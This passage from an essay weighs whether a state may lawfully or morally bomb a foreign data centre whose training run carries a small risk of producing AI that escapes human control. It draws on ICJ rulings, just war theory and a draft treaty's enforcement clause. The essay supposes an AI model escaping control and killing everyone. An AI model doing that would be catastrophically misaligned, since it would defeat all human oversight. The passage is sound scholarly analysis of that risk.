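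Covert sabotage might not avoid the problem. The Court held that a state may not coerce another, even by means short of force, over matters the other is free to decide, such as its economic system. A cyberattack meant to make State B give up its AI industry could well break that rule.

In its *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice (2003) considered how much a state must prove. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. The following April, an American warship struck a mine, and the US Navy attacked two more groups of platforms. The Court put the burden of proof on the United States and found that it had not met that burden in either case. The satellite images of the supposed missile site were unclear.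 The Court called mines with Iranian serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence that Iran had laid the one the warship struck. Since the United States could not prove who had fired a missile that had already hit a ship, State A would have great difficulty proving that a training run would lead to a future disaster.

The United States had also asked the Court to allow some discretion to a government that judged in good faith what its security required. The Court refused, because the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". State A's sincerity would therefore not help it much before the same court. The Court also noted that the United States had apparently never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that attacking them had not been necessary. A government that bombed a data centre without first protesting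 about the training run would face the same difficulty.

Some of this law remains disputed. The United States believes that any illegal use of force can count as an armed attack, and the judges in the Nicaragua case expressed no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, a paper on self-defence, Roscini (2026) reports that several scholars accept force against an imminent attack, but finds that force against a merely possible attack has "no basis whatsoever" in the text of Article 51 or in the general practice of states. Even the more permissive position would not allow force against State B, because no attack of any kind is on its way.

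The law could be mistaken, and an illegal strike might be morally right. Lazar accepts that, in principle, a state might run out of alternatives to force long before its enemy attacks. He still wants international law to keep its restrictions, because governments almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its side effects.

### Two measures of a defensive response

Lawyers disagree about what a defensive response must be proportionate to. On the quantitative reading, the scale and effects of the response should match those of the attack. The *Oil Platforms* judgment supports this reading. The American operation of April 1988 destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels as well as the platforms. The Court judged this disproportionate to the mining of one warship, which was badly damaged but did not sink, with no loss of life.

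The teleological reading measures the response against its purpose of defending against the attack. Roscini describes this as the mainstream view among scholars, and he prefers it because strictly matching the size of the response to the size of the attack could deny a victim the only defence that would work. For example, troops may seize an island almost without a fight, but removing them may take a whole fleet. Roscini still checks the response against the size of the original attack, because one that greatly exceeds it may have turned into punishment.

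On the quantitative reading, even the smallest bomb exceeds the attack State A has suffered, because State B has used no force. State A's lawyers might compare the strike with the expected harm of the training run instead, but that harm is a prediction and not an attack.

The teleological reading allows force only for a narrow purpose, so it may help State A less than its concern with what force will achieve suggests. Roberto Ago, who reported to the UN on the responsibility of states, defined that purpose as repelling an attack and preventing it from succeeding, "and nothing else". The victim's right to fight therefore ends once it has defeated the attack. State A would have no such stopping point if its purpose were to remove the danger of superintelligence. State B could buy new chips, so State A might need to bomb the replacement data centre, then the factories that make the chips, and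 then any other country that offered to host State B's researchers.

The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which a defender of the catastrophe-based view could cite, does not show that a state may use force when nobody has attacked it. The judges declined to rule out even the use of nuclear weapons when a state's very survival is at stake, so the law can tolerate enormous force for a grave enough reason. But they were considering extreme circumstances of self-defence. According to Roscini, lawyers can assess whether a response is necessary and proportionate only after establishing that there is an armed attack to respond to. In State B's case, no armed attack has been established, so neither question arises.

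### The data-centre strikes of 2026

Data centres became targets in two wars in 2026, and these attacks may look like precedents for State A's attack. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though the drone may have been aimed at something else. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented case of deliberate military strikes on commercial data centres.

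Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, points out that an attacker has to find this out before it attacks, and says Iran more likely struck because its enemies might have been using the buildings. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, describes a wider strategy of trying to answer military strength with economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington for making the centres serve the American military as well as civilians. On each of these accounts, Iran was trying to hurt its enemies' armed forces or economies, not to stop a dangerous AI.

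The legal assessments also depended on whether the centres had a military use. In war, a building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. UNIDIR found no public information on whether these centres were supporting military operations. Just Security's analysis adds that the United States normally requires its cloud contractors to store defence data on American soil or on its own bases. If no armed force was using the centres or almost certain to use them, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian property.

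Under the same analysis, a data centre that is currently training or running military AI can be a target, because destroying it would disrupt the enemy's operations, but it does not become a target just because somebody once trained a model there that an army now uses. Suppose State A and State B were already at war, and the company was training a civilian chatbot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. That risk would not make the data centre a military objective, but it would become one if the company were training a far safer model that helped State B's artillery to aim.

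The Just Security analysis leaves aside whether Iran had a right to use force against the Emirates and Bahrain, although Iran's bombardment brought both countries into armed conflict with it. State A would face that same question, and even a finding that Iran's targets were lawful would not answer it.

Ukraine gave a different reason for its attacks on Russia. In October, its drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, disrupting email, payments and navigation across the country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the raids as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. The buildings housed Yandex's supercomputers, which ran on American chips that Russia will struggle to replace, so the raids probably set back Russian AI. But Russia is already years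 behind the United States and China, and according to the article the raids should have almost no effect on the global race. Preventing superintelligence is therefore unlikely to have been Ukraine's aim.

Retaliation is at least an act-based reason, since it refers to something Russia had done. It would not be a lawful ground for starting a war, because states have a duty to refrain from armed reprisals. Ukraine did not need such a ground because it was already defending itself against an invasion. The remaining legal question was whether it had chosen lawful targets.

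The strategist Phillips O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects data centres to count as legitimate strategic targets from now on, and to be attacked even in conflicts short of war. He may well be right, and if such attacks became routine, State A's strike would look less shocking, but they would not give it a legal basis. Customary law develops from both what states do and what they believe the law permits, and neither Iran nor Ukraine claimed a right to destroy computers because a model might escape control. When Iran threatened the Gulf's data centres again in October, it said it would attack them if the fighting resumed.

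### If the first attack is also the last

The act-based view is easiest to accept when the victim can survive the first attack. A country hit by a surprise attack suffers terribly because it waited, but it also benefits from a rule that prevents many wars over dangers that would never have materialised.

If State A is right about superintelligence, that bargain no longer works. The first event everyone could recognise as an attack might leave no survivors, and it might follow from a company's mistake during lawful work, without any earlier wrongful act.

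Walzer's reasoning gives this reply some support. He defended Israel's first strike partly because "there are threats with which no nation can be expected to live". He was writing about threats from enemies, but a nation cannot be expected to live with a threat of extinction just because it comes from a careless company. Traditional just war theory also recognises what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, a rare case in which even deliberately killing civilians may be necessary to avert an unconscionable threat. Defenders of the traditional theory can say that this exception is for a country already fighting an aggressor, but they would still have to explain why the aggressor matters so much when the alternative is that everyone dies.

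Those who hold the act-based view can compromise without abandoning it by supporting limits that states agree on in advance. A government that secretly broke those limits would commit a recognisable wrong while other countries still had time to respond. But this works only against a government that has accepted the limits. State B has not, so State A would still have to wait for an attack, which it would not survive if its fears are correct.

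## The case for allowing preventive force under fixed conditions

A third position would let a state use force even before an attack is imminent, but only under conditions that everyone knows in advance. Its main authors wrote after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2002, President George W. Bush's administration had announced that it would act against serious threats even if it was uncertain when or where an enemy would strike. These authors had weapons and terrorists in mind, but they faced much the same problem as State A, which needs an exception to the ban on preventive war that does not destroy the ban.

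### Luban's exception for rogue states

In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004), a philosopher of law at Georgetown University, thinks states should refuse to act on the usual argument for fighting early, because a general rule allowing it would cause too many wars. That argument is that a state's security is worth defending, and that if war is coming anyway, it is better to fight now than later on worse terms. Luban accepts that both claims are sometimes true.

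Luban uses rule consequentialism, so he judges a rule about war by what would happen if most states obeyed it most of the time. Walzer's argument depends more on the rights of states, which Luban thinks Walzer takes too much for granted.

Luban imagines replacing the UN's rules with a general licence for preventive war, and finds three faults in it even if every government acts in good faith. First, it would justify far too many wars. Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 that such a principle would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other, and Luban adds North Korea and Japan, Israel and Syria, and several other pairs. Second, the decision to attack would rest on judgements that people make badly. No government can measure a distant threat precisely, and the leaders of the threatening state may not know themselves what they will want in a few years. Third, the licence would make rivals more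 dangerous to each other. Each could attack on the basis of calculations that the other cannot foresee, so each would have reason to fear the other, and the licence would make that fear a ground for attacking.

The licence would also make war a routine part of politics. Governments constantly make decisions about weapons, alliances and troop movements, and any of these could become a reason for war. A critic could ask how many wars are too many, since early wars are supposed to replace worse ones later. Luban replies that nobody can test this by experiment, so people have to judge from history. In the twentieth century, the states that treated aggressive war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people.

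Luban's exception comes from the case of Nazi Germany. He thinks Britain and France might have been justified in attacking in 1935 or 1936, because Hitler had preached aggression for years and was visibly rearming for it. Luban would therefore allow preventive war against a "rogue state", which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. For such a state, he judges imminence by probability rather than time, so an attack that is very likely, say above 80 per cent, counts as imminent even if it is years away.

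He adds restrictions to keep the exception narrow. The threat must be an armed attack that would violate people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, he argues, Japan would have been justified in attacking Pearl Harbor. Only the threatened state may strike, so Iraq's weapons programmes might have justified a war by Iran or Israel but not by the United States. The estimate of probability must also rest on the enemy's record, policies and likely intentions.

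Luban explains this last restriction with a calculation. If the chance of an attack in any one year is p, the chance of at least one attack in N years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The number of years needed to reach a threshold T is therefore:

N = log(1 − T) / log(1 − p)

If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year, the chance that it will have attacked reaches the 80 per cent threshold after just over fifteen years. Luban refuses to call such an attack imminent. A rival with a yearly chance that low probably does not intend to attack. The total rises only because, over fifteen years, something may go wrong or somebody may change their mind, and he does not think either possibility justifies a war today.

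State B fails almost every part of this test. Its government is not militaristic, it has no history of violence, and nobody there is planning an armed attack. By the same formula, about 1,600 training runs with a one-in-a-thousand risk each would bring the total risk above 80 per cent, but all of it would be the risk of an accident. Luban also considers ignoring the source of a danger, since a person facing death may not care whether it comes from terrorists or from a factory's poison. He objects that this would allow states to attack a country for emitting large amounts of greenhouse gas. On his account, State B's data centre is more like that country's power stations than like Hitler's army.

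Someone who holds the catastrophe-based view can use Luban's method to argue against his conclusion. His restrictions are meant to limit the number of wars, and a rule that allowed force only against the very largest training runs might permit few wars too. A rule consequentialist would also have to count human extinction among the possible results of a rule that forbade force. But Luban allows only potential victims to strike, and that restriction would exclude no country here, because a loss of control over AI would threaten them all.

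### Enemies who respond to threats

In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, the philosopher Henry Shue (2005) replied that Luban had underrated one of his own objections. Shue describes Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, which is a little unfair, since Luban denied that the United States could attack Iraq on preventive grounds. But Shue says much more than Luban about the danger that rivals will turn each other into threats, a problem the economist Thomas Schelling had analysed during the Cold War.

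Shue compares two worlds. In one, states generally obey a rule against striking first. Governments there can usually wait safely, because their rivals probably won't attack. Some states will still break the rule, and their victims may suffer terribly, but the rule removes a common motive for war, the fear that whoever waits will be hit first. In the other world, states may wage preventive war. Each government knows that its rival might strike early, so each has a reason to strike earlier still, and both can honestly claim self-defence.

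This danger depends on the two sides adjusting to each other. Shue therefore makes an exception for enemies he calls predatory, who are determined to destroy their victim whatever the victim does. They are already hostile, so a threat of preventive attack cannot make them hostile, though it might make them desperate. He was thinking mainly of certain terrorists, and knew of no government then in power that was unconditionally committed to attacking the United States.

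Shue thinks a government must state precisely whom it may attack, even when its enemies are predatory, and must not keep changing the list. Vagueness can help ordinary deterrence, because an opponent who doesn't know exactly what would provoke retaliation may be more cautious. But a vague threat of preventive war frightens states that had no plan to attack and gives them a reason to do so. Shue cites John Bolton, an American official who defended the invasion of Iraq partly on the ground that Saddam Hussein had kept a group of nuclear scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons.

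State B is not predatory, and what it does next depends partly on State A. A threat to bomb the data centre might persuade State B to cancel the run, but it might also lead State B to hurry the training, hide the next data centre or put air defences around it. State A would be threatening the people building the system, who can respond, although a defender of the strike could say that the predatory enemy would be the escaped AI, which no threat would deter. A vague warning about "dangerous AI projects" would also alarm every other country with a large data centre and capable engineers.

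### Probability in place of imminence

Others share Luban's view that imminence should not be a matter of time. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by how certain it is that someone will unjustifiably violate rights. In 2020, Jamal Nabulsi proposed a test of "sufficient risk", which replaces imminence with the probability and size of the harm.

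These tests treat State B differently. By Vergara's standard the strike would be preventive, because a one-in-a-thousand chance is nowhere near certainty. Under a test of sufficient risk, the eight billion lives at stake might make up for the low probability. If State A may simply multiply the probability by the number of lives, the test will permit nearly everything the catastrophe-based view permits and will hardly restrict force. If State A must also show a minimum probability, and the minimum is Luban's 80 per cent, its estimate is eight hundred times too low.

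### Holding both sides to account

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane are more concerned with who makes the decision and what happens to them if they are wrong. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, start from the basic human rights of all people, including those in the country under attack. They argue that preventive war can be justified only within institutions that hold states to account, and propose the following procedure:

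1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states as a condition of getting permission.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agrees in advance that an impartial body will evaluate the operation afterwards.
3. That body examines whether the state's claims were accurate and its force proportionate. States that opposed the operation must answer for the accuracy of their own claims.
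4. Either side may face sanctions, depending on the findings.
5. If the Security Council blocks the operation, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own procedures for accountability before and after the use of force.

Buchanan and Keohane also try to stop powerful states from evading the penalties. A state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so it could place assets in escrow beforehand. Escrow helped to end the American hostage crisis with Iran in 1981. To stop a permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing a report that condemned its own war, the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the report as procedural, since these cannot be vetoed. Article 51 of the UN Charter is much less demanding. A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Council, but it writes the report itself and faces no stated penalty if others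 find it unconvincing. Banta (2018) criticises proposals of this kind but considers Buchanan and Keohane's among the most sophisticated.

State A would have to explain to the Council why it thought the training run could escape control. It might have to deposit compensation for the technicians' families before any aircraft took off. These requirements would discourage a government that was bluffing or had not examined its evidence carefully.

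The evaluation afterwards would be harder. In Iraq, inspectors could search for the weapons that had supposedly made the war necessary, and Buchanan and Keohane point out that nine months after the invasion the United States had not shown that any existed. Investigators in State B could use surviving records to check State A's claims about the size of the run and what the company meant to do with the model. But they could not observe whether the finished model would have escaped control, because State A would have destroyed it, so they would have little evidence to test State A's estimate of one in a thousand.

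The procedure would also put much less pressure on State A's opponents to be careful. If they blocked the strike and the system then killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish them for being wrong. Buchanan and Keohane want both sides to be careful, but here only State A could expect to be punished for its worst possible mistake.

The democratic coalition also fits AI poorly, because it would exclude China, whose cooperation is essential to a worldwide limit on training runs. Buchanan and Keohane later preferred arrangements in which a state agrees in advance to let a chosen group of states intervene on its territory under specified conditions. Such an arrangement would suit an AI treaty better, since members could accept enforcement when they joined, but State B has not agreed to one.

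The philosopher Steven Lee made the more basic objection that anyone defending preventive force must show how a state can be liable to attack when others merely expect it to commit aggression, and that Buchanan and Keohane had not done so. A fair trial makes a court more likely to convict the right person, but it does not make that person guilty. Similarly, a careful Security Council vote would not show that State B's technicians had lost their right to life. State A's position is worse than the one Lee criticised, because State A does not even expect State B to commit aggression. In *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane replied to Lee that they aimed to show that preventive force could be justified if states decided on it through an appropriate institution.

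An institution might still be useful even if Lee is right. In the introduction to the essay collection *The Ethics of Preventive War*, Deen Chatterjee summarises an argument by the philosopher Michael Blake that the law may forbid a state to wage preventive war on its own, even when the war would be morally justified. Such a law is useful because it forces states to present their case to an impartial international community. For Blake, international law demands evidence that a state already has the moral authority for a war, rather than providing that authority. State A would owe other countries this evidence even if it was right about the danger.

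### Protective Actions in the draft treaty

Article XII of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted applies several of these ideas to AI. It allows any member state to take "Protective Actions" to prevent the development of superintelligence. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51. They reason that superintelligence would threaten every member wherever it was built, and that members may need to take "pre-emptive actions" because of the speed of the threat. Most just war theorists would call many of these actions preventive, because a member could act against a project that was still far from producing superintelligence. The draft also does not explain how training an AI model could amount to the armed attack that Article 51 requires.

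Before using force, a member needs credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as economic sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement, immediately or as soon as security permits, in which it explains the purpose of the operation, identifies the targets and commits to stop under stated conditions.

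The draft forbids members to use an operation as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or extracting resources. An operation must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or the attacker decides the threat is over. The treaty's Executive Council reviews every operation afterwards. If it finds that the force was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions against the attacker or require the attacker to give up AI hardware.

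Similar treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues prefer to be explicit because they think clear consequences deter violations better, and because written conditions may help to prevent misuse. If State A also announced publicly that it would stop bombing once inspectors controlled the chips, State B could end the attack by letting the inspectors in. If State B later bought more chips, State A would need new evidence and a new statement before attacking again. The conditions therefore help to prevent an endless campaign against everything that might contribute to superintelligence.

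The controls before an attack are much weaker. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the consensus of the Executive Council, but a Protective Action, which can include bombing a data centre, formally needs no prior approval. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling. To encourage this, they would require a member suspected of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

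The later review is also less independent than the one Buchanan and Keohane wanted. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so if either carried out the attack, it would be one of the two members reviewing its own conduct.

The draft gives even less guidance on how many deaths would be acceptable. Members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Force must be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities", which judges force by what is needed to stop the project. State A could argue that killing forty technicians was proportionate because no smaller attack would have destroyed the chips, but that would show only that the deaths were necessary. Proportionality of resort also requires State A to consider whether stopping the run was worth forty lives and the risk of a war.

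Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges; the airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but not that doing so was lawful or wise. Iran and Iraq were also under international obligations that limited their weapons programmes, whereas State B is under no comparable obligation to limit its training runs.

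### A computing limit as the trigger

A government can rarely prove what a foreign company is aiming at, particularly if the company says it is building a chatbot. The government has a better chance of estimating how many chips the company is running and for how long. Although Article XII refers to activities "aimed at" superintelligence, the best evidence against State B would probably be that its training run had exceeded the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

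Fixed conditions bring back a test based on the act of computing, because unlimited training might end in disaster. State A would need to show that State B had exceeded a set limit on training, not that this particular run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Such a test answers part of Luban's complaint about poor judgement, because an amount of computing is easier to estimate than the probability of an unprecedented event. It also offers some of the precision that Shue demanded.

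However, the training limit is only a rough guide to the danger. Scher and colleagues set it low because, as they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Training DeepSeek-R1 would have broken it. Other violations could be much smaller, because the treaty would also ban any cluster outside a monitored facility with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An attack on such a cluster would mainly protect the ban, as would an attack to enforce Yudkowsky and Soares's threshold of about eight chips.

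Members could also change the computing limit. Better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so a limit that seems cautious today may be too high in a few years. Scher and colleagues let the treaty's authorities revise it. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but it weakens the precision that Shue thought essential. State B might begin a run below the limit and become a target because other countries then lowered it. Chatterjee reports that the political theorist Chris Brown doubts that rules can settle when anticipatory force is justified in such an uncertain world. The need to keep revising the limit gives his doubt some support.

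If State B had joined the treaty, crossing the line would break a promise. That would be the kind of wrong McMahan requires, even if the run was harmless, but it might not be grave enough to justify killing the technicians, who had made no promise.

### States that never joined

Article XII explicitly covers non-members, so it would apply to State B anyway. Scher and colleagues include non-members because a ban will not prevent superintelligence if one country remains free to build it. They expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing economic sanctions where necessary. However, a treaty normally binds only its parties, and the countries most likely to need coercion would be those that had never agreed to the rule.

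Article 51 does not solve this problem. If it gives State A a right of self-defence against the training run, State A does not need Article XII to authorise the strike. If it gives State A no such right, other countries cannot create one against State B by signing a treaty among themselves. They also cannot agree to set aside the UN Charter because, as Buchanan and Keohane note, Article 103 gives the Charter's restrictions on preventive force priority over all other treaties, including the Genocide Convention.

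Under the treaty, members would still promise not to treat a Protective Action that met its conditions as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If China and the United States both kept that promise, a raid by one of them on State B would be less likely to start a war between them. State B would have made no such promise. It could call the airstrike an armed attack, on much stronger legal grounds than State A had for calling the training run one, and claim a right to defend itself. It could not complain through the treaty's procedure, because only a member can accuse another of misusing Protective Actions.

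The UN Security Council could provide a sounder legal basis. It can authorise preventive force. UN members have also agreed to carry out its decisions, so a resolution limiting training runs could bind State B without its signature. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the Council's five permanent members. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council among the measures a state should normally try first, but they do not require the Council's approval. If Russia, France or Britain vetoed the resolution, Article XII would still let State A attack.

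## Can an accidental danger justify force?

Writers who would allow preventive force were mostly thinking of enemies who might choose to attack. State B has made no such choice, and State A fears an accident that would kill the company's executives and their families along with everyone else. Luban left dangers of this kind out of his exception for preventive war, and most of the just causes on Hurka's list are wrongs that somebody commits. But an accident can also involve wrongdoing, because people can be reckless with a danger they sincerely hope to avoid. State A's case therefore depends partly on what particular people in State B have done and partly on whether it is permissible to harm people who have done nothing.

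### Liability and responsibility

Traditional just war theory and its critics disagree about what makes people liable to force, meaning that they have lost their right not to be attacked. McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, explains that the tradition calls people innocent if they have done nothing to lose this right, and that "innocent" here means currently harmless, not free from guilt. McMahan (1994) notes that some writers say "materially innocent" to keep the two meanings apart. A murderer asleep in a prison cell is materially innocent, while a reluctant conscript firing a machine gun is not. State B's technicians are hard to classify this way because they are hurting nobody today, but will have helped to kill everyone if their training run ends in a loss of control.

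In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan argues that liability to force depends on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, or for another grievance that provides a just cause, rather than on whether a person is harmless. He applies this test to each person separately, so a civilian can be liable and a soldier can be innocent.

A high probability of future harm does not satisfy this test by itself. McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a greater than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, even with the best treatment. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to lock him up for life, as a kind of quarantine, if nothing milder would protect other people. But this would still wrong the boy, because he has done nothing to lose his rights.

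McMahan describes three ways people can become liable before they attack anyone. They may commit an initial offence that makes an attack more likely, plan an attack, or form a firm intention to kill. Nobody in State B has planned or intended any harm, so State A would have to point to an initial offence.

McMahan imagines a violent husband who holds his wife captive for the two days before he leaves on military service. She reasonably believes that he may kill her. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but the captivity and the threat to her life together can. If he were also cheating on his taxes, that would not strengthen the justification, because the offence has to contribute to the danger and be evidence of it. McMahan reasons similarly about Iraq in 2003. If Iraq had possessed the weapons it was accused of hiding, it would have broken the 1991 ceasefire. That breach alone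 would not have justified a war, but the breach and the threat from the weapons together might have.

A company that hid alarming test results from its regulator would have committed the right sort of offence, and so would a government that secretly exceeded a treaty's limit on training. On this reasoning, a broken promise too minor to justify killing anyone could still count alongside the danger it created. McMahan's examples all concern future attacks, so applying his reasoning to an accident goes further than he does. But his general test refers to unjust threats, which could include threats that nobody intends.

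### The people in and around the data centre

The executives are the most likely to be liable, since they started the run, can stop it and expect to profit from it. If their researchers told them that the model may escape control and they hid the report, they are knowingly risking other people's lives. Executives who never ordered the tests that any careful company would run are less responsible, but they are still negligent because they should have discovered the danger. Executives who tested the model thoroughly, published the results and honestly concluded that it was safe may not be to blame at all.

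Engineers differ widely in what they know. The people who design the training may understand the danger better than the executives do, while a technician who replaces faulty chips may know only that a large computer has to keep running. McMahan holds that liability varies with responsibility. He thinks that conscripts who don't know about their government's plan for an unjust war bear very little responsibility or liability, so any attack on them must meet a very stringent proportionality test. Like these conscripts, the technician may not know about the danger, but the technician is already contributing to it.

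The officials who licensed the run may have failed in a legal duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and possibly irreversible harm. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. If they are right, State B fails in a legal duty when it licenses a run without examining the risk, whereas a country that shuts off its own oil exports is only exercising its legal rights. But the same duty binds State A, and a government's failure to regulate does not make everyone in its licensing office liable. An official who took a bribe to ignore a warning is far more responsible than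 one who correctly applied a weak rule.

Guards contribute a little by keeping out anyone who might interrupt the run, though they may know nothing about AI. Cleaners do the same work they would do in any office, and the neighbours contribute nothing. State A cannot plausibly call the cleaners or the neighbours liable, and it has only a slightly better case against the guards.

The executives and licensing officials probably work in another city, so the bombs would mostly kill technicians, guards and cleaners. McMahan finds the same mismatch in preventive wars, where political leaders make the plans but the attack hits soldiers who may never have heard of those plans.

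### Danger without fault

If the people in State B have acted in good faith, State A might argue that it does not need to prove fault. Philosophers have long debated innocent threats, people who endanger others through no fault of their own. In an example from Robert Nozick, a man thrown down a well will crush the woman trapped at the bottom unless she destroys him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the woman may kill him because he will otherwise violate her right not to be killed, even though he cannot help it. Michael Otsuka replied that the falling man is no more responsible for her danger than a bystander, whom she may not kill to save herself. McMahan also denies that such a man is liable.

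Thomson's argument would support State A's use of force only against people who are themselves the threat. Even on her view, the cleaners and neighbours are bystanders. The technicians are somewhere in between, because they would have helped to build the system, but the system would do the killing.

McMahan's position is harsher on people who choose a risky activity. Elsewhere he imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads towards a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but chose to do something that everyone knows can kill. McMahan therefore thinks the driver is liable and the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive. By the same reasoning, State B's executives could be liable even if they had taken every precaution.

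Critics object that if so little responsibility is enough, many civilians will be liable in any war, because their votes and taxes helped start it. In State B's case, customers whose subscriptions paid for the training run could also be liable. But if liability requires much more responsibility, many ordinary soldiers will escape it too.

The pedestrian can also see the car coming. Lazar notes in *Just War Theory* that philosophers' examples usually assume everyone knows all the facts, and he warns against relying on intuitions about far-fetched cases. State A itself estimates that 999 out of 1,000 such runs would never have escaped control. McMahan says that soldiers cannot be responsible for an unjust threat when there is in fact no threat, so in most cases State A would have killed people who endangered nobody.

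State A could answer that imposing the risk is itself a wrong. Nobody can get everyone's permission before doing anything that might hurt them, and banning every such activity would stop all traffic. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. People accept this partly because they use the roads too, and because the law limits how much danger each driver may create. State B's run would expose everyone on Earth to nearly seven times that yearly risk on a single occasion, and one company would choose the level of risk. People elsewhere would have good reason to feel wronged even if the run caused no harm.

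But being wronged by a risk does not give people a right to kill whoever imposes it. Someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit wrongs the villagers. They may block the road, but they may not shoot the driver just because there might be a crash. State A's equivalent of blocking the road would be to interrupt the run without killing anyone.

### Harming people who keep their rights

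State A needs a lesser-evil justification for harming people who are not liable, and that requires much more than a net reduction in harm. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If any net gain were enough to override people's rights, those rights would protect them very little.

Lazar reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that few people think harms should simply be added up. Many give more weight to harms that people directly cause or intend. The forty deaths would be a side effect, so State A is in a better position than the surgeon. But it would still be killing forty people, whereas if it did nothing, it would be failing to prevent an accident that others caused.

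McMahan would override the ban on deliberately attacking innocent people only if holding back would be disastrous from an impartial standpoint, so State A could not give its own citizens more weight than State B's. State A would easily meet this condition if it knew that the run would kill everyone. Any threshold that allows exceptions would allow killing forty technicians to save eight billion people, and the technicians would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand, however, the strike replaces a small risk to the technicians with almost certain death.

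A defender could answer by considering the choice before anyone knows who will be on shift. If State B has fifty million inhabitants, each has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being among the forty, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the catastrophe. Everyone in State B would then have reason to prefer the strike. This is a strong argument if the estimate is right and the strike does not lead to a war. But nobody in State B has agreed to the strike, and State A can find out who is in the building before it attacks.

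Even when the stakes are high enough, a lesser-evil justification limits what State A may do. McMahan thinks that if quarantine would work, society may not kill the boy with the dangerous genes, even though killing him would be more certain. Similarly, State A should try cutting the power to the data centre before it bombs the building, even if bombing is more reliable. McMahan also thinks society would owe the boy compensation, perhaps including considerable efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible. State A would likewise owe compensation to the technicians' families, even if it was right about the danger.

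### The plea of necessity

International law has a similar defence. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on state responsibility. Article 25 allows a state to plead necessity for breaking an international obligation, whatever the other state has done. The plea is available only under strict conditions:

- The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril".
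- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation must not itself exclude the plea.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation of necessity.

State A could rely on the survival of humanity, because the essential interest may be one that the whole international community shares. The other conditions are harder to meet. The peril must be objectively established, although some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence available at the time clearly shows the danger. State A cannot use the plea if it has a lawful alternative, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. If State A had trained similar models or sold State B its chips, State B could argue that State A had substantially contributed to the danger.

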